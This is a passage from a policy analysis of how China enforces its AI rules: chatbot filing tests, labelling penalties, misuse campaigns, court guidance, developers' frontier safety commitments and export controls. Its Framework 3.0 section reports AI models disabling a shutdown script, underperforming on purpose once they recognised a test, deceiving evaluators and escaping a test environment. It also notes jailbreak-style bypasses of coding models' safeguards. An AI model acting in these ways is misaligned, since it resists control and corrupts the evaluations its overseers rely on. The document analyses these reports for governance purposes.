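The provider applies to the internet office of its province. It submits an application form, a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials access to the service so they can try their own questions. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again and issues a filing number. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a shorter registration with the provincial office. Companies that supply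 deepfake technology to others must file separately, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) lists 31 risks and requires three tests. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted the same approach in November 2025.

| Test | Questions the provider must prepare | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
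|---|---|---|---|
| Risky questions of all kinds | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test stops a provider from passing the second with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model has to discuss them acceptably.

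Eight of the 31 risks concern "core socialist values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image and splitting the country, as well as terrorism, violence and obscenity. Nine more concern discrimination. The provider needs at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14, such as leaks of trade secrets or private data. None of the 31 is about helping someone make a biological weapon or a model escaping human control. The 2024 document did advise providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for misuse in making weapons. But it attached no questions or pass rate to this advice, so a developer can complete the filing without testing for any of these dangers.

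A model can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, and the provider writes the questions for its own assessment. Polluters who choose their own testing firms have a similar advantage, but with AI models, officials can check the result by typing in questions the provider hasn't seen.

By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the national filing. The total must be much higher now, since Beijing alone had 259 large models by October 2026. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven phone-based AI services had completed filing, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). One was Apple Intelligence, which Apple had launched in the United States 21 months earlier. Trade tensions and the search for Chinese partners may explain some of that delay, but Apple evidently didn't think it could launch in China before applying.

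A provider that skips filing is more likely to lose its service than to be fined. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version dropped them. Where no statute sets a penalty, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and can suspend the service only if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. App stores add to the pressure, and Merits & Tree reports that Huawei's store now checks generative AI apps for filing and labels.

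### Political censorship as a test of compliance

The filing tests put the most weight on political content, so censorship best shows what firms do when the central government cares most about an issue. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) summarises several sets of tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeated the official position. Three European assessments found that the controls extend beyond domestic politics, for example by distorting answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

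The controls also persist where no Chinese official is checking. Wang cites the China Media Project, a research group, which found that a Ugandan chatbot built from Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Some foreign companies tried and failed to remove pro-Party bias from a DeepSeek model. A power plant can turn off its scrubber when inspectors leave, but a developer would have to do more work to remove a behaviour it has trained into a model, so this kind of compliance should last longer.

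The tests may exaggerate how much of this firms do deliberately. A model trained on text from China's censored internet would repeat official views even if its developer made no effort to comply. Outright refusals are harder to attribute to training data, and HRIC describes political requirements as increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed. Wang's summary gives no failure rates, so the evidence shows that the controls are widespread but not how often they fail.

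Firms have unusually good reasons to comply with the rules on political content. They know roughly what officials will ask, the answers are easy to check, and failing the test can keep a product off the market. An official with no training can tell in seconds whether a model has refused a question about Tiananmen, but only a specialist can judge whether its advice on growing a virus would work.

### Three rounds of labelling penalties

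The rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The CAC announced three rounds of penalties over the next eight months.

| Date | Who was penalised | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Mobile apps | Warnings, rectification orders, removal from app stores |
| 12 February 2026 | 13,421 user accounts | Penalties on the accounts; over 543,000 items removed |
| 28 April 2026 | CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI | Summonses, rectification orders, warnings, penalties for responsible staff |

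The November details come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*, and the February figures from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The February cases involved invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fabricated incidents. They had missing labels in common, but the CAC seems to have picked cases in which the content was also deceptive.

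The April round is the most informative because all three services belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest internet companies. TechNode reports that they had broken the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling rules. A CAC official said there was no room for compromise. Yet neither TechNode nor Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) mentions a fine or a suspension. ByteDance could easily afford to add labels, and the rule had been in force for almost eight months. It presumably failed to comply for commercial reasons, since many people who make videos with AI would rather not disclose it.

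The CAC's notice of 2 September, which Xinhua carried in full, is the closest thing to a follow-up on whether the three services penalised in April improved. In it, the CAC credits Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot with stronger labelling, but these are different services, and the notice gives no test results. An outside test would also need some care, because a video without a visible label isn't always a violation. Under the rules, a provider may omit the label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling.

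### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC ran its first campaign against AI misuse in the spring of 2025 and announced a second on 30 April 2026. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* lists the available sanctions as administrative penalties, correction by a deadline, suspension and, in serious cases, referral to the police.

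| Campaign | AI products | Items removed | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase (to 6 July) | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase (to 2 September) | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

The 2025 figures come from CGTN (2025). The September figures must cover only the second phase, since the first phase had already exceeded 6 million items.

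The first phase targeted AI services for unfiled models, weak safety filters, data poisoning and missing labels. Besides the products in the table, it removed nine open-source datasets and 1,300 AI-related goods from sale. The second phase targeted what people make with AI, which probably explains why the number of products fell while the number of accounts nearly doubled.

In the July results, the CAC named Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu (better known as MiniMax) for safeguards they had added, as MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) confirms. Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking, Zhipu had built a model to review images and text, and DeepSeek had added checks for abnormal training data. An entry by Digital Policy Alert describes the investigation as "involving" the five companies, which could wrongly suggest that they had been caught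 breaking the rules. The September notice masks the names of penalised accounts, and of the sites and platforms that hosted offending AI agents, so outsiders can't find out who ran them or whether they broke the rules again.

Most of the 14,000 products were probably small. China had about 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, according to Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, and the CAC's count includes AI agents, which anyone can set up on a large platform within minutes. Shanghai's results in the 2025 campaign also suggest this, since the city took down about 2,700 agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

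Shanghai's numbers also cast doubt on the national totals. Its 2025 campaign had removed over 820,000 posts by 12 June, about 85% of the national total the CAC announced eight days later. In 2026 the city reported 4.87 million items removed or blocked between 13 May and 26 June, according to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026). That is about four fifths of the national figure for the first phase. Xiaohongshu and Bilibili are based in Shanghai, but Douyin, Kuaishou and Weibo are in Beijing and Tencent is in Shenzhen. Either Shanghai's office worked much harder than the others, or it counted differently. If counting practices vary this much between cities, the twelvefold rise in removed items from 2025 to 2026 doesn't prove that enforcement became twelve times stricter.

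Platforms remove most of the content themselves, on instructions from the local internet office. The totals mainly reflect deletions by their moderators, which are a small burden for a platform. Even if all 11.6 million items removed in 2026 had been AI-generated audio or video clips, they would equal only about 0.6% of the two billion such clips that Xinhua says were produced in 2025.

Local offices seem to prefer correcting firms to punishing them. Zhejiang's office gave major platforms individual compliance advice, and Guangdong's called them to a meeting and had them fix problems one by one. According to the September notice, AI products whose operators refuse to correct a violation face warnings, fines, removal or closure, but the notice doesn't give the number fined. The app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have begun rechecking samples of the apps they already carry. The notice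 doesn't give the share that fail, which would be more useful evidence than any of the campaign totals.

### Resold access and criminal cases

Small operators have received the harshest sanctions. In 2026 a trade in cheap access to large models spread across Chinese social media. China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) describes the illegal version, in which an operator registers or buys many accounts for foreign models such as ChatGPT and Claude, connects them through a server abroad and sells access in China far below the official price. Starting such a business costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan.

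In June the Ministry of State Security warned that some resellers substitute weaker models, sell users' data or plant malicious code. Researchers including Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested more than 400 of these services and found nine that injected malicious code. The trade also undermines filing, because it gives the Chinese public access to models that no internet office has reviewed.

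Shanghai police detained one operator for 37 days. After his release on bail, he wrote in May that he had obtained model access illegally, repaid his gains and expected a conviction. The offence concerned how he got the access, and China Newsweek mentions no penalty for offering an unfiled model. A lawyer told the magazine that bypassing a foreign platform's identity checks might count as breaking into a computer system.

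The arrest led other operators to shut down and one supplier to start asking resellers for an internet business licence. But in October, reporters from China Central Television still found paid access to Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi on second-hand marketplaces (*AI大模型付费权益“低价共享”靠谱吗？*, 2026). For 4.7 yuan they bought ten minutes on a shared Kimi account, whose owner could read everything they typed. The highly publicised arrest hadn't deterred these sellers, although their business was closely related. They dealt in Chinese models, so the report doesn't show whether the trade in foreign ones recovered.

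In January 2026 a court heard the appeal in China's first case of an AI service provider receiving a criminal sentence over obscene content its product generated, according to Merits & Tree's January issue. The outcome matters for companion apps because it bears on whether a developer is responsible for sexual conversations that users start.

### What the violations were about

The official accounts of the 2026 campaign name eleven kinds of violation, four in the first phase and seven in the second.

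| Subject | Kinds of violation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Vulgar rewrites of classic novels; false information; violence and vulgarity; AI agents with obscene material | 4 |
| Safeguards and procedure | Unfiled models; weak filters; missing labels | 3 |
| Deception | Impersonation; AI-run accounts posing as people | 2 |
| Minors | Disturbing videos for or about children | 1 |
| Data | Data poisoning | 1 |
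| Dangerous capabilities or loss of control | | 0 |

The categories overlap, since an obscene AI agent can harm minors and impersonation is often a means of fraud. The CAC also doesn't break down its totals by category, so we can't tell how many of the 5.61 million items concerned children. Personal data is missing from the table because the authorities usually deal with it separately. In May 2025, for example, China's National Cybersecurity Information Center cited 35 apps, including Zhipu's chatbot and Kimi, for collecting data they had no right to or didn't need, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

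The campaign came closest to addressing dangerous capabilities in July, when the CAC noted that MiniMax detects and blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. So the regulator does regard this as part of a developer's job. In principle, the CAC could apply its "weak filters" category to a model that helps people write malware, without any new rule. But its published examples all concern other problems, and it described MiniMax's safeguard as good practice without naming any company that lacked it.

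### Suing over harm

People harmed by an AI service can sue without waiting for an internet office to act. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance for judges on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). Liability usually requires fault. Under Article 3, judges assessing fault should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, how serious its risks were, what the developer did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible.

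That last factor could give safety tests some legal weight. If a model causes harm and its developer skipped a test that competitors routinely run, the victim could argue that the developer was careless. Article 3 doesn't mention such tests, though, so judges would have to draw that conclusion themselves.

Article 7 covers harmful falsehoods, such as a chatbot telling users that a real person has been convicted of bribery. If that person sends the provider initial evidence and proof of identity, the provider must stop the chatbot from repeating the claim. A provider that doesn't act in time is liable for the damage. Chinese courts had already decided such cases both ways. The provider won the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination, but another provider lost over a model that had invented a criminal charge, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).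 The newspaper adds that the top court's adjudication committee wouldn't rule out liability without notice if the infringement was obvious, though the opinion has no separate article on this.

The procedural rules may matter as much as the rules on liability. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video can ask for an injunction before the case is decided. In a copyright case, the claimant must show that the AI produced the content and that the content closely resembles their work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data and how its model works (China Youth Daily, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, 2026). If a party withholds evidence without good reason, the court can accept the other side's account of it (The Beijing News, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, 2026). Courts can thus press developers to disclose records that outsiders would otherwise never see.

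Other parts of the opinion protect developers. Training a model on personal information that is already lawfully public generally doesn't infringe anyone's rights, provided the use is reasonable and the person hasn't objected. People who release code modules as free, open-source software and disclose the functions and risks can avoid liability, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). If judges extend this to the weights of open models, it would cover some of China's most capable systems, and their developers might have to do little more than disclose the risks to avoid liability. The court left open whether training on copyrighted works without permission is legal, because views differed too widely.

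Lawsuits, like scandals, work only when someone can trace the harm to its source. Nobody can sue a developer just for failing to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and compensation after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

### Is the leniency deliberate?

Zhang, whose theory of regulatory cycles also covers AI, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the leniency is strategic. In her view, the rules give the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal state support for the industry to companies, investors and local governments. She thinks foreign observers pay too much attention to how restrictive the rules look. She argues that this approach helps Chinese developers compete in the short term, but warns that regulation could fall so far behind that serious accidents result.

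Much of the record is consistent with officials choosing leniency to promote AI. The CAC dropped its proposed fines in 2023. In 2026 the top court told judges to show tolerance for failed innovation, and that July Wuhan, Xiamen and Hangzhou published drafts of new measures to promote AI. The ByteDance case is especially hard to explain by a lack of legal powers. The CAC said the three apps had broken several laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments in force since January 2026 had raised that law's penalties, but the reported sanctions were still only warnings and orders.

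Officials are lenient mainly towards large companies that correct a violation when told to, and they are most lenient on subjects other than political content. They make developers pass a political test before launch, and the models' behaviour suggests that developers take it very seriously. Small operators have gone to jail. Zhang's account of the rules as a signal to industry explains the treatment of ByteDance well, but it doesn't explain why Apple had to wait for a filing.

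Singer and Sheehan offer a less fixed account, in which Beijing shifts between control and growth as its view of China's technology and economy changes, loosening the rules when leaders feel that China is behind and tightening them when they feel confident. That fits 2026 fairly well. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model close to the world's best, in the same summer that the companion rules took effect and the CAC ran its largest AI campaign so far. But the penalties for big developers didn't become noticeably heavier, which is what Zhang would expect.

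A repeat violation would help decide between them. If inspectors find CapCut's videos unlabelled again, ByteDance will have ignored a direct order, the kind of conduct that brought heavy penalties in data protection. Another warning in that case would be strong evidence for Zhang's view.

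## Whether developers keep their frontier safety commitments

None of the violations the CAC named in its 2026 campaign concerned a model's dangerous capabilities or the loss of human control over it. China deals with those risks mainly through frontier safety commitments, in which developers promise to test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models.

To judge whether a developer keeps its frontier safety commitments, we need to know whether it discloses its safety work, whether it tests models for severe risks before release, and whether a bad result would stop a release. A company can publish a long account of its safety work without testing for severe risks, or test thoroughly and release a model despite bad results. Outsiders will find it hardest to check whether a bad result would stop a release, because a company that shelves a model after a bad test has little reason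 to announce it.

### What the developers promised

In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu (Z.ai) and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among them.

The Chinese text closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies worldwide made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical wording and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, though others joined later. The two sets of promises differ most on what happens after a bad result.

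| | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety measures; explain a model's capabilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework; be open about severe risks |
| Testing | Have experts try to make a model misbehave before each release or update | Assess severe risks, including before release |
| Bad result | Define "risk baselines"; no stated consequence for crossing one | Set risk thresholds; if safeguards can't keep a model below them, don't develop or deploy it |

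The Chinese testing clause prioritizes a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company could satisfy it without checking whether the model helps people make a biological weapon. The text comes closest to addressing loss of control in the sixth commitment, on research, where companies promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. They also promise "appropriate" safety measures for open-source models. Each company decides what is appropriate and sets its own risk baselines, so it can choose baselines that its models already meet.

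Singer suggests that the Chinese text leaves out firm red lines because the government wanted to show it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies did lasting damage.

The commitments name no inspector and no penalty for a breach, although the signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". The alliance works under the guidance of MIIT, and MIIT's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments. Singer thinks this backing gives them more weight than a purely private pledge. An earlier pledge and recommendations from the alliance fed into the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company might comply because it expects the commitments to become law. But MIIT also has the task of making the industry grow.

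### What they have disclosed

In July 2025, seven months after signing the commitments, DeepSeek and other large companies used CAICT to publish accounts of how they had carried them out. So at least some signatories kept the promise to disclose safety measures, although the disclosures were self-reported.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Singer co-wrote, is less favourable. It describes a second round of commitments at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, and notes that DeepSeek was absent. One objection is that this "second round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies could not yet be expected to sign. If so, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence of its intentions, especially as it had just reported on the first round. The dispute matters less than it seems, because even signing would have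 committed DeepSeek to little more than it had already promised.

The article also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The July disclosures don't contradict this, because they concerned the Chinese commitments, which a company can carry out without publishing any threshold at which it would hold back a model. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, and none was Chinese. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so at least eight signatories had published no policy, and some of those were not Chinese.

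The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared eight AI developers in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It listed a published safety framework for each of the five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but none for the three Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba). In the overall grades the institute published that winter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in the C range. The three Chinese companies were in the D range, as were Meta and xAI despite having frameworks.

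These comparisons may understate what Chinese developers do. An index based on published documents will miss tests that a company keeps private, and a Chinese company may report to officials what an American one puts on its website. But if a company never publishes its threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the company later ignored it.

### What outside tests have found

Since many Chinese developers release their models' weights, outsiders don't have to rely on the companies' accounts. CAICT itself tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all signatories, and published the full results in November 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises them:

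| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Testers without expert knowledge who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts. Nearly a tenth of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. All 15 models were open-source, so a poor rating could not undo their release.

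The ratings show that a state institute can test for cyber misuse and will publish unflattering results about leading companies, but not what the developers knew beforehand. Each company may have run similar tests and accepted the result, or may never have tested for cyber misuse at all.

CAICT seems less concerned about other severe risks. In its accompanying report, it ranks loss of control over very advanced AI as a "medium-low" priority, because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term. The report doesn't cover biological, chemical or nuclear risks. CAICT observes that Chinese safety tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests emphasize frontier risks more.

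Concordia AI itself monitors a wider range of risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the project, which began in 2025 with models from 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Because one organisation assesses all the models, the results are easier to compare than the developers' own assessments. Regular reports show whether the risks are growing.

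Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By the summer, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

Risk can rise even while safeguards improve. If, hypothetically, a new model is three times as useful to an attacker as the old one but answers 40% of harmful requests instead of 60%, the danger doubles (3 × 40/60 = 2). Part of the reported rise could also be due to a change in measurement, because Concordia AI launched a new version of the monitoring platform in July. Concordia AI can only publish its findings and has no power to delay a release.

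Foreign governments also test Chinese models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. While the weights were still unpublished, the British and American government testing institutes assessed the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A gap like this lets outsiders test a model before its weights are published, which can't be undone. But eleven days is a short time to find a serious problem, and Moonshot had no obligation to wait for the results.

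### What developers held back in 2026

The best evidence that a developer will limit a model because of a severe risk comes from Moonshot, which had not signed the original Chinese commitments. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Moonshot had removed material related to hacking from the training data and from the exercises used to train the model by trial and error. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models had to find and exploit software vulnerabilities:

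| Version | Score | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the restrictions | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| With the restrictions | 81.0% | 19.0% |

The restrictions made Moonshot's model less dangerous by doubling its failure rate, but the released model still succeeded about four times out of five and was better at hacking than its predecessor. Because the weights are meant for anyone to download and modify, a skilled user could also try to train some of the missing ability back in.

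Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would push the absolute frontier of hacking ability forward. This limit depends on what other developers release. If every developer observed it, open models would stop getting better at hacking, but once any rival publishes a more capable model, Moonshot can match it and still meet its stated aim. A threshold like those in the Seoul commitments would stay fixed however capable rival models became.

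Zhipu took a different approach with GLM-5.3. Concordia AI reported a staged release in September 2026, in which the company opened access to the model in steps. By 22 October the weights were available for download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The delay may have given Zhipu time to find and fix problems. The staged release would be stronger evidence of restraint if Zhipu had said in advance which test result would stop it from publishing the weights.

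Concordia AI reports that ByteDance set up a new safety department in the autumn. This fulfills the first of the Chinese commitments, which requires a company to create such a team and appoint someone to lead the work. The department's influence will depend on whether its head can overrule the people who want to launch a product.

These companies changed what went into a model, when people got it or who was responsible for its safety. None of them is known to have cancelled a release because of a severe risk, though outsiders would probably not hear about it if one had. Developers also have strong reasons to publish their models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open releases helped Chinese startups attract investors and talent, and that limited access to chips makes it hard for them to serve users while training the next model. A company in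 that position would lose a lot by holding back its best model, and the voluntary commitments carry no penalty for releasing it.

### Framework 3.0 on loss of control and open weights

The government's technical advisers take these dangers more seriously than developers did in their 2024 commitments. The standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026 under the CAC's guidance. The framework describes models that break rules to complete a task, gain system access without permission, deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse on a test after recognising that it was a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and calls for vigilance about this.

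According to the framework, such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. If a model can hide an ability from its testers, a good result is weaker evidence that the model is safe to release.

The framework is fairly even-handed about open weights. Users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't send a fix to every copy. But the developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders find them hard to audit. Openness therefore makes it easier to check what a developer discloses, but harder to act on a bad result found after release.

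The verbs partly determine how much of this binds a developer. Chinese laws and regulations usually express a duty with *yingdang* (应当, "shall") and a prohibition with *bude* (不得, "must not"), but the framework's governing principles contain neither. The table compares some of the principles' wording with a sentence from a binding export announcement that the commerce and science ministries issued a month later.

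| Wording | Source | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| "Encourage" (鼓励) innovation | Framework 3.0 | None |
| "Actively study" (积极研究) common rules for catastrophic risks | Framework 3.0 | None; a plan for research |
| "Promote" (推动) laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Framework 3.0 | None yet; a plan for new rules |
| "Ensure" (确保) that AI always remains under human control | Framework 3.0 | None; a goal for which no one in particular is responsible |
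| Exporters "shall" (应当) register before exporting listed technology | Export announcement | A legal duty |

The framework isn't binding, so even the word "shall" would create no duty in it. Its separate safety guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI aren't binding either. The principles also make innovation the "first priority" and allow room for mistakes, though they call for timely measures against risks to human survival.

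The framework may still influence later rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that its previous version could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. For example, if TC260 turned the passage on models that deceive evaluators into a filing test with a pass rate, and the CAC's reviewers began to use it, developers would have to run it before launching a public chatbot.

### MIIT's benchmark

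In July 2026 a research centre under MIIT also invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will assess models on six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 specific risks in five categories. The chatbot filing tests also cover 31 risks, so the new benchmark may examine much the same things.

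The benchmark's tests for "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, could reveal dangerous weaknesses. But none of its six dimensions covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The centre said the benchmark would help companies comply with rules, and the published plans don't give the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) any power to block a model that scores badly. Companies are also helping to build the test they will take. Their expertise is useful, but they would benefit from an easy test.

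### Export controls and the power to stop a release

The export announcement of 16 October 2026 looks more like a power to control releases. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but since the day of the announcement companies have had to register before exporting anything on the draft list.

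The draft would cover the strongest Chinese models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the criteria for large models given by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster: more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, more than two trillion parameters, or capabilities among the world's top ten. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

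But the exceptions cover most of the ways in which these models reach foreign users:

| How a model goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an app, a website or a connection to the developer's servers | Not covered |
| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on a company's own cloud servers abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
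| Other installation of a restricted model abroad | Needs an export licence |
| Model trained on the state's "core data" | Banned |

The commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that automatic licensing would in effect let companies export as soon as they had declared the export. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad, according to the account Stan quotes. The main details companies have to register are who is exporting and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and what it is worth. These don't include test results for dangerous capabilities, so an official processing the form would have no reason to notice that a model was dangerous.

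Two items on the list do concern severe risks. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The ministry justified this partly by the need to keep AI under human control, a phrase TC260 also uses. If officials apply the ban to general models that can make malware, and not only to tools built for that purpose, they could stop the open release of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data would look like sensible preparation. They seem more likely to apply it only to the specialised tools, because the ministries promised automatic licences for open-source releases and, according to the commerce ministry's published answers, consulted the main companies before issuing the draft.

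Even the broader reading would leave large gaps. Export controls don't apply to a model that a company uses internally or offers only within China. The CAC can keep a public chatbot off the Chinese market by refusing its filing, but the filing tests don't measure severe risks. The ethics review measures cover more of the development process, but the committee that reviews a project usually belongs to the developer.

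Some Chinese scholars want to close these gaps. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Hui, who led one of the draft AI laws, has argued that the State Council should have explicit legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that pose extreme risks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may treat open models differently depending on their risk. Neither idea has become law.

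Officials may not need a formal power to delay a model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in July the authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, a consultancy's newsletter, Schaefer refers to a "willingness to slow model releases" as part of China's long-term strategy. After what happened to Didi, few companies would ignore a private request to wait. But officials can make such a request only if they know that a model is dangerous, and none of the AI measures now in force clearly requires developers to report bad results from their own tests to them.

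## How far the older evidence predicts AI enforcement

Most of the research on Chinese enforcement is about air and water pollution, food and phone apps. How far it applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles those areas in the factors that decided how rules were enforced. Six of these factors recur, and the table rates each area on all six. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

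| | Pollution | Food | Personal data | AI content | Frontier testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority in Beijing | High since about 2013 | High after scandals | Moderate, unless national security is involved | High, above all for politics | Rising, but no binding rule |
| Ease of measurement | Good where there are sensors | Good only for substances inspectors test for | Good for consent requests, poor for tracking | Good for labels and refusals | Poor |
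| Number of firms | 24,620 large plants and many small ones | Very large | Millions of apps | About 6,600 AI companies | Roughly ten |
| Local dependence on them | High for big plants | High for big dairies | High in a few cities | High in a few cities | High in a few cities |
| Visibility of harm | Smog is obvious, sulphur dioxide isn't | Visible late, if someone connects the cases | Usually low | Often high | Low until there is an accident |
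| Who takes the reading | Beijing for city air, plants for their own emissions | Companies and local inspectors | State institutes and app stores | Providers, then CAC reviewers | Developers |

The first two conditions seem to matter most, and enforcement needs both. The sulphur dioxide target for 2001–2005 was numerical but had little political backing, and China missed it. Food safety has been a priority since 2008, but quarterly inspections still missed the lead in Tianshui. Having few firms to regulate helps less than one might expect, as the Changsheng case showed.

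AI content largely meets both conditions, so the better results from pollution control should carry over to it fairly well. Testing for dangerous capabilities meets neither condition well, and its closest match in the older evidence is petroleum and mercury pollution in border rivers, which didn't count towards officials' promotion.

### Ten developers in four cities

There is also reason to expect stronger AI enforcement than the table suggests. China has perhaps ten developers whose models come close to the world's best, and nearly all are based in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai or Shenzhen. The central government doesn't need a county bureau to find them. Supervising them is more like closing a few power plants, which took no extra enforcement officials, than checking a million dairy farmers.

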